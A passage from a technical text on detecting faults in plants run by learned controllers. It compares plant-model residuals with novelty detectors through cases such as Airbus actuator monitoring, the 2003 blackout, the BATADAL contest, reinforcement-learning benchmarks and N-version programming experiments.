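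The healthy pump delivers 0.085 cubic metres per second instead of the modelled 0.1, which makes the residual −18 mm a minute. The command-dependent threshold is 14.5 mm at full speed, so the monitor will almost certainly raise an alarm within a minute or two. A pump that had lost 15% of its flow through wear would give the same residual.

The alarm wrongly indicates a fault, and an operator who believed it might stop a healthy pump in the middle of an emergency. But it does show that the plant is operating where its model no longer holds, which also affects the forecast. The model predicts that the tank will reach its lower limit in 104 minutes, but at the pump's real flow it will take 60.

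Raising the threshold outside the calibrated range would silence the alarm but make real faults harder to detect. If the engineers allowed for a 20% error there, a pump could lose up to a third of its flow at full speed before detection was certain. They can instead store the calibrated range with the model and attach it to every alarm, so that the operator knows whether a large residual came from conditions within that range. Better still, they can extend the range by running the pump at full speed for half an hour on a quiet day. Such tests are more valuable with a learned controller, which may send commands that the old controller never sent.

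### Oscillating actuators at Airbus

Airbus has used a plant residual in service to detect oscillatory failures, which are rare but affect the weight of the whole aircraft. In an oscillatory failure, a faulty component in an actuator's control loop, usually an electronic one, makes a control surface such as an elevator swing back and forth. Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023), in *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft*, explain that this puts extra loads on the structure, which designers have to reinforce if the aircraft can't detect the failure within a few oscillations. Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret (2016), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System*, also explain that early detection saves weight by avoiding this reinforcement.

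On the A380, the flight control computer runs a model of each hydraulic actuator and subtracts the predicted position of the control surface from the measured one. The deliberately simple model treats the hydraulic pressure and the damping as constants and leaves out the force of the air on the surface, so the residual grows when the commands change quickly. On one recorded flight with a healthy elevator, the residual reached about 1° during rapid movements and regularly passed 0.2° even in a quieter period.

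Airbus handles model error by checking the shape of the residual as well as its size. The computer splits the residual into frequency bands and counts how often it crosses a threshold in alternate directions. A brief model error during a manoeuvre produces a few crossings and the count then falls, whereas a real oscillation keeps crossing the threshold. Airbus tested the method in simulators and during several hundred hours of flight on four aircraft, and reports that it detects every failure it is required to, without false alarms. In the tank, the shape of the residual can't distinguish a leak from a pump error, because both give a steady residual.

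The check assumes that the flight control law's command is correct, and separate techniques monitor the control law itself. Airbus separates these two tasks, as the algebra of the plant residual requires.

Future aircraft may need to detect smaller oscillations, so engineers tried a better model that estimates the damping and the air force during flight. On the same recorded data, the average model error fell from 0.032° to 0.013°. With a threshold of 0.25°, the simple model now caused several false alarms and the better one caused none. But when the engineers added an artificial oscillation of 0.4° to the recording, it appeared smaller in the new residual because the estimator had absorbed part of it. With that threshold, the new method could not have detected anything below 0.4°. Both methods found the oscillation in about 0.7 seconds, so the main benefit of the better model was fewer false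 alarms. According to Keijzer and colleagues, nonlinear filters have since become part of industrial practice, and a certified version flies on the A350.

Other researchers have tried most of the remedies above on this failure. Keijzer and colleagues list a design that decouples unknown inputs, and Pons, Jauberthie and colleagues learned models of the failure with parameters given as intervals. Keijzer and colleagues themselves use worst-case bounds. They assume, for example, that the hydraulic pressure lies between 15 and 29 newtons per square millimetre. From such ranges they calculate, at every moment, the largest difference in speed between a healthy actuator and the model. This gives upper and lower limits on an observer's error. If the lower limit rises above the upper one, no healthy actuator could have produced the data.

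The team proves that the method causes no false alarms while the assumed ranges hold, and derives the conditions under which it is certain to detect an oscillation. They believe designers will leave out the structural reinforcements only if they have such guarantees. The method needs 120 arithmetic operations per evaluation. It won a competition on a benchmark from Airbus and Stellenbosch University, and the team also checked it on two hours of healthy flight data. Two hours is far too short to establish a very low false-alarm rate, so the evidence for one is mostly the proof, which depends on the assumed ranges being correct.

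### The 2003 blackout

Power networks can have a more abrupt kind of model error. State estimation depends on a list of which lines are in service, and a single wrong entry can make accurate meters look faulty. In the earlier substation example, 6 MW was missing and the statistic $J$ was 12 instead of about 1. A bad meter could explain both values, but so could accurate meters if a third outgoing line carries 6 MW and the model lists it as switched off.

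This happened on a much larger scale during the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry, reconstructs the afternoon at MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in much of the Midwest. MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes, and its results fed a contingency analysis, a program that calculates what would happen if another line or power station failed.

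At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230-kilovolt line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the link that would have automatically updated its status in the model. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the problem, he had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

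Colleagues noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the timer, but the state estimator failed again. A 345-kilovolt line in southern Ohio, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. It was in a neighbouring coordinator's area, and its status did not update automatically in MISO's model either. The system engineer suspected this line by 15:09, but the operator on duty said, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer kept trying to solve the model on that assumption for another 20 minutes, until the operator telephoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out. The state estimator worked once the line's status was corrected, and full automatic operation resumed by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

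The mismatch reflected a real difference between the network and its model. The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on power flows around Cleveland and Akron, where the blackout started. It mattered only because its wrong entry in the model disabled the state estimator, and without the estimator MISO could not work out that losing another major line would overload the rest. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force puts more weight on other causes, above all the line failures due to overgrown trees and the computer failures at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. MISO also regarded its tools as still under development at the time, and a working state estimator would have helped only if somebody had acted on its results.

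FirstEnergy's control room had a simpler detection problem the same afternoon. After two servers failed, the pens on its strip charts drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. An alarm for unusually low noise would have caught this within minutes, but the inquiry found no sign that any operator noticed.

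## Testing residuals against novelty detectors

The tank calculations show which failures a plant residual and a novelty detector can reveal in principle. Engineers have to run both on the same data to find out how well each works in practice. The result depends heavily on how they set up the test, and a few choices can determine in advance which method does better.

### What makes a comparison fair

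Both detectors need the same false-alarm rate for a fair comparison. In the tank, lowering the threshold on a single residual from 8.5 mm to 5.7 mm makes misses much rarer but raises false alarms from four a day to 66. If one detector's threshold is set to limit false alarms and the other's to limit misses, the difference in their results will mostly reflect the thresholds.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a residual with normally distributed noise $\sigma_r$ and a fault that shifts it by $m$ in a known direction,

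$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_r}\right).$$

In the tank, $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_r$ is 4 mm. A 20% pump loss at half speed shifts the residual by 12 mm, which gives an AUROC of 0.999. A 2% loss shifts it by 1.2 mm and gives only 0.62, but summing ten minutes of residuals raises the AUROC to 0.999. Two detectors can therefore get very different scores from the same information if they use different lengths of data.

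A high AUROC can also overstate how well a monitor will work when it runs every minute. With a threshold of 8.5 mm, the residual with an AUROC of 0.999 gives four false alarms a day and still misses one faulty reading in nine.

Failures of the plant, the sensors and the controller need separate scores, because a single score hides which failures each detector is good at detecting. As the failure table for the tank showed, the plant residual reveals a worn pump but not a bad response to a burst main, while the novelty detector on demand does the opposite. In a test with nine worn pumps and one burst main, the residual would detect 90% of the failures and the novelty detector 10%. With one worn pump and nine burst mains, these percentages would be reversed.

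Finally, the test data must not come from the plant model under test, because the model error would then be zero and the residual would look more sensitive than it is. In the tank, the smallest pump loss that an hour of residuals is certain to reveal would appear to be 0.5% instead of 10%.

### The BATADAL contest

*The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes BATADAL, a 2017 contest that compared a physical model with data-driven detectors on a simulated water network. Seven teams from universities and companies tried to detect cyber attacks on the network, C-Town, which is based on a real one and has 429 pipes, seven tanks and 11 pumps. The simulated attackers interfered with pumps and valves, and in some events also falsified readings.

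Each team received a year of hourly readings from normal operation, covering 43 quantities including tank levels, pump flows and pressures. A second record contained seven attacks, which the organisers had only partly labelled. The organisers scored the entries on a third record, in which seven new attacks took up 407 of the 2,089 hours.

The score combined speed with accuracy:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{\text{TTD}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{TNR}.$$

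$S_{\text{TTD}}$ is one minus the average fraction of an attack that passes before the first alarm. TPR is the fraction of attack hours with an alarm, and TNR is the fraction of healthy hours without one. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.25, while one whose alarm never stops scores 0.75 because its $S_{\text{TTD}}$ and TPR are both 1 and its TNR is 0.

| Method | Attacks detected | Score | Attack hours flagged (of 407) | False-alarm hours (of 1,682) |
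|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic simulation | 7 | 0.970 | 388 | 5 |
| Outlier tests, a neural network and principal components | 7 | 0.949 | 375 | 69 |
| Principal components | 7 | 0.927 | 341 | 5 |
| Neural networks that forecast tank levels | 6 | 0.894 | 362 | 45 |
| Rule checks and a neural network that reconstructs readings | 7 | 0.802 | 349 | 541 |
| Rule checks, statistical patterns and hydraulic relations | 7 | 0.773 | 134 | 14 |
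| Classifier trained on labelled attacks | 3 | 0.534 | 161 | 195 |

The winners, Housh and Ohar, were the only team to build their detector on a hydraulic simulation. They estimated demand across the network from the readings and ran the EPANET simulator with those estimates. They subtracted the simulated readings from the recorded ones and classified the differences as normal or abnormal. Their detector flagged six attacks immediately and the seventh within a few hours.

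The cleanest comparison is between the hydraulic simulation and the third-place entry, a principal-components detector from Giacomoni and colleagues, because both had exactly five false-alarm hours. The simulation flagged 95% of the attack hours and missed 19, while the principal-components detector flagged 84% and missed 66.

The second-place entry, from Abokifa and colleagues, is harder to judge. It flagged more attack hours than the third-place entry, from Giacomoni and colleagues, but it also had 69 false-alarm hours, compared with five. Over a full year, those rates would produce about 360 and 26 false-alarm hours, respectively. Giacomoni and colleagues might have flagged just as many attack hours if they had accepted as many false alarms.

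Brentan and colleagues placed fourth with a learned-model residual. They used neural networks to forecast each tank's level from pump flow, upstream pressure and the hour of the day, and a statistical test to detect sudden changes in the forecast error. The detector missed the last attack. Its score is 0.896 in the text of the paper, but its two component scores average 0.894.

The scoring rule strongly favours sensitive detectors. Flagging an attack at once instead of missing it adds at least 0.071 to the score, as much as 480 hours of false alarms would subtract. Taormina and colleagues chose this bias because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. As a result, a detector that raised false alarms in almost a third of all hours without an attack finished above one that did so in less than 1% of them. Many operators would probably have switched off the first detector. The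 rule also measures delay relative to an attack's length, so an alarm one hour into a two-hour attack scores the same as one five hours into a ten-hour attack.

BATADAL gave the hydraulic simulation an unusual advantage. Every team received the same computer model of C-Town that had produced the readings, so Housh and Ohar's model had the right pipes, pumps and valves. Demand was also regular and followed similar patterns in all three records. This probably helped them estimate demand at hundreds of junctions, since 43 readings are too few to determine each one independently. In a real network, engineers don't know the exact roughness of every pipe or the condition of every pump. Taormina and colleagues warn that such uncertainties, or the lack of a reliable model, could make the method less effective.

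The contest provides even less evidence about learned controllers, because the pumps in C-Town followed fixed rules. They switched on when a tank's level fell below one value and off when it rose above another. If an attacker switches on a pump at the wrong time and the system records its true status, the water moves as the model predicts and the plant residual stays near zero. Taormina and colleagues do not explain how the winning detector caught such events. The simulation may have included the switching rules, so that the simulated pump was off while the real one was running. In that case, the detector relied partly on an input residual.

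A learned controller has no written switching rules for engineers to simulate. They would have to run a copy of the network instead, and this method would have the same limits as any input residual.

Seven attacks are also a small sample. A detector with a true detection rate of 65% would catch all seven about once in 20 tries. Because only one team used a hydraulic simulation, we also can't separate the method's contribution from the team's skill.

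### Learned controllers in simulation

Several reinforcement-learning benchmarks use learned controllers to compare novelty detectors with residuals from learned models, not from physical equations. Most involve standard simulated tasks such as Cartpole, where the controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and Reacher, where it moves a jointed arm to a target.

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced an early benchmark built from seven such tasks. In each run, a trained controller operated normally until a fault began at a random moment. Four kinds of fault affected the sensors, and another four changed the machine or its surroundings, for example by altering gravity or adding wind. Danesh and Fern trained models on 10,000 healthy runs per task to predict the next observation, and used the prediction error as the alarm signal.

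The AUROC, averaged over the four types of model, was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changes to the machine or its surroundings. One possible reason is that the models predicted each observation from earlier observations alone, without the controller's commands. So they learned how the machine and its controller behave together. If the controller compensates for a weaker motor, the movement may still look normal.

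Predicting further ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, because the error had time to build up, but made a sudden sensor shutdown harder to detect. Lowering the gain of the tank's observer involves a similar trade-off.

The detectors raised false alarms on roughly 10% of healthy readings in most tasks, and on 16 to 20% in Cartpole. For the tank, a 10% rate would mean 144 false alarms a day. Danesh and Fern write that the rate has to fall by orders of magnitude before such detectors are practical.

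Later benchmarks used PEDM, a stronger learned-model residual that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a group of neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and the command. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) compared PEDM with their own novelty detector, DEXTER, which ignores the commands. DEXTER takes the last ten readings from each sensor, calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the median and the number of peaks, and measures how easily the result can be separated from normal examples.

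The table gives their AUROC scores for five kinds of fault in Cartpole, each in a minor and a severe form.

| Fault in Cartpole | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | DEXTER, minor | DEXTER, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands scaled by a constant factor | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Random noise added to commands | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Constant offset added to commands | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
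| Body mass changed | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Outside force applied | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Scaling the commands resembles wear in the tank's pump, because the actuator delivers a fixed fraction of what the controller commands. With a severe fault, PEDM was far better than DEXTER, and a version of PEDM that summed its scores over time raised an alarm after an average of 1.7 steps, compared with 50 for the same version of DEXTER. With a minor fault, DEXTER did better, taking about 45 steps compared with about 153 for PEDM, in runs of at most 200 steps.

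A single signed residual in the tank would score an AUROC of 0.59 for a pump loss of about 1.5%. Adding up residuals would soon reveal such a loss, so it is surprising that adding up PEDM's scores helped so little. Part of the reason may be that PEDM scores the size of its prediction error and discards the direction. In the tank, a 1.5% pump loss shifts the average residual by 0.9 mm, but the average size of the residual rises only from 2.26 to 2.37 mm. Adding up signed plant residuals can therefore reveal a small, steady fault much faster than adding up their sizes.

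Oddly, DEXTER scored lower on severe faults than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the difference between the two detectors to the longer window that DEXTER needs. In Cartpole, a severe fault may also topple the pole before the window contains many faulty readings.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed further tests that would be difficult for residuals of this kind. Random noise affected either the readings or the machine's state throughout each run. At a random moment the noise, until then independent at each step, began to resemble the noise one or two steps earlier, while its size stayed the same. When the noise affected the readings, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59, only slightly better than chance, and DEXTER did better in 17 of 18 tests. When it affected the state, PEDM averaged 0.57 and DEXTER did better in 11 of 12.

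An ordinary threshold on the tank's residual would miss the same change. Suppose each error of the level gauge becomes correlated with the error two readings earlier but not with the previous one. The mass-balance residual subtracts successive readings, so its standard deviation stays at 2.8 mm. If each error instead has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6 mm. An upper limit would miss both changes, and an alarm for unusually low noise would detect only the second. A test for correlation among residuals would detect both, so the weakness lies in how PEDM's scores were used, not in residuals themselves.

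*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average of a sensor's last ten readings, and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the other nine. The resulting detector, also called DEEDEE, took about two seconds to train, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. In the tests with correlated noise, it did at least as well as DEXTER in 17 of 24 cases.

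PEDM beat DEEDEE on severe faults in Reacher, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that DEEDEE matches or beats other current detectors on standard tests. When the commands were severely scaled, PEDM scored 0.95 and DEEDEE 0.65. PEDM also scored far higher with severe command noise, command offsets and outside forces. In one of the 12 tests with correlated noise in the readings, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82, although the paper says that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12.

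DEEDEE did much better in Pusher, where an arm pushes an object. It beat PEDM in nine of ten tests, but its score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of the ten, whatever the kind or size of the fault. That is suspicious, because a severe fault should usually be easier to detect than a minor one. The average reading may change as the arm moves through its task, even without a fault. Since every fault lasted until the end of the run, faulty readings came later than healthy ones, and a detector could score well by responding only to elapsed time. A run without a fault would show how much of the score this explains.

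On what appears to be the same Reacher test, with altered body mass, DEXTER scored 0.71 and 0.73 in the first paper but 0.85 and 0.88 in the second. A difference of a few hundredths between detectors is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Separating faults from elapsed time

Elapsed time can distort a comparison in the tank example. Suppose a novelty detector scores each reading by how far demand is from its average, and demand peaks every evening. If testers start every fault at noon and compare the readings before and after, the detector appears to detect the faults even when they have no effect, because the evening peak always comes after the fault starts.

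In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) removed this distortion by pairing each faulty run with a healthy run that had the same random seed. They compared each faulty reading only with the healthy reading at the same time step. To show why this matters, they also labelled the later part of entirely healthy runs as faulty. Eight of their 15 detectors, including PEDM, appeared to detect the imaginary fault. DEXTER did not, so elapsed time may not explain its earlier results in Cartpole, although this study did not test Cartpole. In an earlier study by the same team, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when they compared readings at matching times.

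They also fixed the size of each fault before running any detector, so they couldn't choose sizes that suited their method. They trained ten controllers for each of six simulated tasks and repeated the whole test with each controller. Readings from the same controller are not independent, because they all depend on its behavior and on the detectors trained on its data.

The table gives results for the four kinds of fault that worked in all six tasks. Every detector had a threshold that raised alarms on about 5% of healthy steps. In the last column, delay is the number of steps before the first alarm.

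| Detector | Kind | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittag and colleagues' detector | Learned-model residual, smoothed | 0.958 | 13% | 11 |
| PEDM | Learned-model residual | 0.917 | 22% | 12 to 13 |
| Single neural network | Learned-model residual | 0.911 | 24% | 12 |
| DEXTER | Novelty detector | 0.905 | 21% | 46 |
| Distance from the average state | Novelty detector | 0.827 | 39% | 53 |

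At the same false-alarm rate, the three learned-model residuals detected faults about four times as fast as the two novelty detectors. PEDM and DEXTER differed much less in AUROC. On the weakest faults, PEDM scored 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780, whereas DEXTER scored higher on most minor faults in Cartpole. The two studies used different faults and scoring methods, so DEXTER's advantage on small faults does not seem to be general.

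Mittag and colleagues found that their detector was just as accurate by AUROC without a second model that estimates the present state from the next one, and gave alarms about two steps sooner. They had expected this backward model to stop transitions that are hard to predict in both directions from causing false alarms. They recommend the version without it, which is an ordinary learned-model residual with careful calibration.

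Most of the improvement came from averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using each step alone, which raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for medium-sized faults but added four steps of delay. Giving each time step its own healthy baseline added 0.009, and including the commands added 0.010. The gain from commands was probably small because the controllers nearly always sent the same command in the same state. Commands matter more in a plant whose operators retrain the controller, because a model without commands also learns the old controller's behavior.

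Three of the four faults in the main comparison changed the recorded readings after the run, so the controller never reacted to them. The fourth was a stuck actuator. The main scores therefore mostly reflect sensor faults that did not feed back into control. Mittag and colleagues report results for other faults separately, on the tasks where they could control the size of the effect. Some of these faults changed the machine's dynamics while the controller was running, which is closer to what happens when a pump wears out.

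| Task and fault | Distance from the average state | DEXTER | Single neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, readings scrambled in time | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Lunar lander, readings delayed | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Lunar lander, sudden change in dynamics | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Lunar lander, gradual change in dynamics | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Acrobot, sudden change in dynamics | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
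| Acrobot, gradual change in dynamics | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A detector that measured only the distance from the average state performed close to chance whenever the dynamics changed, because each state on its own still looked normal. For changes in dynamics, the single neural network was better than DEXTER on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and worse on the lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft. PEDM beat DEXTER on both changes to the lander's dynamics, scoring 0.79 and 0.73. These results are consistent with the tank calculations for a masked pump fault.

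Every method in the table had difficulty detecting delayed readings. A level reading from a few minutes ago is still a plausible level, so the delay is detectable only when a model predicts that the level should have changed since then.

All the faults in this benchmark affected the readings, the actuators or the dynamics, while the trained controller stayed the same. The results therefore can't show what a residual misses when the controller issues a harmful command and a healthy machine carries it out.

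### Checking commands before they run

A learned-model residual can also test a planned movement before a robot carries it out. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) studied this with recordings of PushT, a task in which a robot moves a small round pusher. Each plan lasted 3.2 seconds and contained 32 target positions for the pusher and the positions it was expected to reach. A learned model predicted each next position from the current position and target, and the monitor compared that prediction with the plan.

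Or used 700 unaltered samples and 5,250 with artificial changes of six types and five sizes. A score based on the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.982. A novelty score based only on unusual movements in the planned positions had an AUROC of 0.592, partly because two of the six types of change affected only the targets, not the positions.

The design strongly favours the residual, as Or acknowledges. Each change affected only the positions or only the targets, so it directly broke the relation the residual checks. If a controller planned an unwise movement and predicted its result correctly, the positions and targets would still agree and the residual would be small. To find out whether the movement is safe, the robot would need to check a forecast against a limit.

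Detection got worse when Or combined three scores by taking the largest. The scores were for unusual positions, unusual targets and a version of the residual. The combination had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.972 for the version of the residual alone. An unusual but harmless movement can raise the combined score of a healthy plan above that of an altered one. In the tank, high evening demand could have the same effect if engineers merged the novelty score with the plant residual.

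Or's results also show that average precision can make a weak detector look strong. It measures how well a detector places altered samples at the top of its ranking. Because 88% of the samples were altered, a random ranking would have scored about 0.88. The score for unusual positions reached 0.901, only slightly better. In a working plant, where faults are rare, the same detector would produce mostly false alarms.

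### A fair test for the tank

None of these six studies compares a plant residual with a novelty detector on a real plant run by a learned controller. BATADAL had a physical model, but its control rules were fixed. The reinforcement-learning benchmarks used learned controllers without computing a residual from physical equations. All of them used simulated tasks or plants. A direct comparison could be made on a real tank, and most of the work would be collecting enough data.

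Engineers would first need separate periods of healthy operation for building the detectors, setting their thresholds and counting false alarms. The period for counting false alarms has to be long. If false alarms occur at random, a detector that averages one a month has about a 5% chance of raising none in 90 days, so 90 days without a false alarm is reasonable evidence that the rate is below one a month. A week without one is very weak evidence. Several alarms in a row from the same cause should count as one, because the operator has to investigate only once.

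Next, they would create faults while the controller is running, so that it can mask them. Partly closing a valve at the pump's outlet imitates wear, and opening a drain imitates a leak. For sensor faults, they could change the gauge reading before it reaches the controller, as Jung did in the engine study. They should fix the fault sizes in advance and include some near the limit of detection. Pump losses of 2, 5 and 10% would reveal much more about the effect of model error than a 20% loss, which the plant residual detects easily.

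Controller failures are riskier to create, but the tank drains slowly enough to keep the risk manageable. With demand at 0.06 cubic metres per second and a command of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the level falls by 36 mm a minute. If the engineers stop each trial at 2 m instead of 0.5 m, they have nearly 28 minutes to observe the detectors and still keep most of the reserve. They should also test the forecast check in these trials, with its limit set to the same 2 m.

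The test should also include unusual conditions that the controller handles well. If demand rises to 0.09 and the network correctly sends 0.9, a novelty detector with a limit of 0.08 still raises an alarm. The input is outside the training data, as the alarm indicates, but the controller has not failed. The results should list such alarms in a separate column, because counting them as detections would overstate how well the detector finds failures, and counting them as ordinary false alarms would ignore that it correctly identified a novel input.

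Each kind of failure needs many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of pump losses of a given size, the engineers would need 29 successes in 29 trials. If they allowed one miss, they would need 46 trials. At an hour per trial, 29 trials would take nearly four eight-hour days, and that covers only one size of one fault. The time required may explain why researchers prefer simulation.

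A simulator could do some of this work if it differed from the plant model in realistic ways. It could include a pump curve that flattens at high speed, a demand meter with a small error and a gauge with occasional extreme readings, while the residual still uses the simple mass balance. The engineers could then simulate the same demand with and without each fault, which is impossible on a real tank. They would still need real data to check whether the simulator's errors matched those of the real plant.

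Finally, they should repeat the test after retraining the controller. The mass balance would stay the same, although its threshold would vary with the new commands. A novelty detector trained on the old controller's commands might raise alarms simply because the new controller behaves differently. The comparison should include the time and data needed to retrain the detector, even if its detection rate recovers completely.

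## Checking that the two alarms do not fail together

Two alarms that each detect 90% of failures together detect 99% only if their misses are independent. A plant residual and a novelty detector work very differently, but they can still have common-cause misses, which are failures that both miss for the same reason. Neither detects a bad command in a familiar state, and they often read some of the same sensors.

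### Three meanings of independence

Engineers may call two detectors independent because the detectors have separate code and hardware, use separate information, or have statistically independent misses.

If the two detectors use separate code and hardware, a computer crash or programming error in one doesn't disable the other. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) cites a similar requirement in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, for "sufficient independence" between a controller and its monitor. Engineers have to look for common causes, which disable both parts at once, and for cascading failures, in which one part causes the other to fail. Once they have removed these, they can treat the learned component as not safety-related and apply its safety requirements to the monitor instead.

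Two detectors have separate information if they use different sensors, models and data. The tank's mass balance and its novelty detector both use the demand meter, so they share information even if they run on different computers.

If each detector misses 10% of failures, we can multiply the two rates to conclude that both miss 1% only if their misses are statistically independent. This means that knowing one detector missed a failure doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too.

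*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a program's failures as a region in the space of all situations it might face. Similarly, each of the tank's detectors has a region of failures it misses, and the chance that both miss a failure is the total probability of the overlap. Writing the detectors separately may give the regions different shapes, but it doesn't determine how much they overlap.

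Suppose the tank suffers 100 failures, and both alarms detect 85 of them. The residual alarm alone misses five bad responses to burst mains, the novelty detector alone misses five masked pump faults, and both miss five bad commands in familiar states. Each alarm therefore misses 10% of the failures, and 5% go undetected by both, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The overlap would be the same even if the alarms had separate computers and sensors.

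### The cost of correlated misses

If two detectors miss failures with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each detector misses 10% of failures, the probability that both miss the same failure is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The table shows the share of failures missed if the operator acts on either alarm and if the operator waits for both.

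| Correlation of the misses | Missed when either alarm is enough | Missed when both alarms are required |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (the lowest possible) | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Acting when either alarm sounds catches at least as many failures as relying on one alarm, but it causes more false alarms. If each detector raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours, and these are independent, the operator faces about 174 hours with false alarms a year instead of 88. Requiring both alarms cuts this to about one hour a year, but misses almost a fifth of failures if the misses are independent.

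The Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK protects its reactor with an either-alarm arrangement of two systems, one based on software and the other hard-wired. Littlewood and Rushby write in *Reasoning about the Reliability* that estimating the reliability of such a pair remains very difficult.

Misses can be correlated simply because some failures are hard for any detector to find. Suppose one failure in ten is so small that each alarm misses it 91% of the time, and each alarm misses only 1% of the rest. Each alarm then misses 10% of failures overall. Even if the two alarms' misses are independent within each group, 8.3% of all failures will be missed by both.

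### Programs that failed on the same inputs

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The argument that this would make software very reliable assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before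 entering the experiment.

In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine version failed on all 323, although chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure.

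About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later experiment at UCLA, in which the programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance. Only two of those faults were identical.

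Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, and that the UCLA programs were small too. More importantly, the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by Eckhardt and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities. That team, which included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

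Knight and Leveson had a much stronger case about independence. Their own data show that extra versions help, and they did not claim otherwise. On average, a majority vote among three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 18 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed roughly 600 times less often. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises later experiments, in which diverse systems typically failed ten to a hundred times less often than single ones.

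AI coding agents also make some of the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to agents built on 23 models and had them write the program in three languages. Among the 48 versions that passed the 200 tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many versions computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the language didn't remove the correlation.

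A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst trio still failed 419 times. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the versions share.

### A monitor with its own sensor

These experiments compared programs that do the same job, but a monitor does a different job from the controller it watches. Popov and Strigini (2010) argue in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* that the same difficulties affect a main program paired with a checker, in a subtler form.

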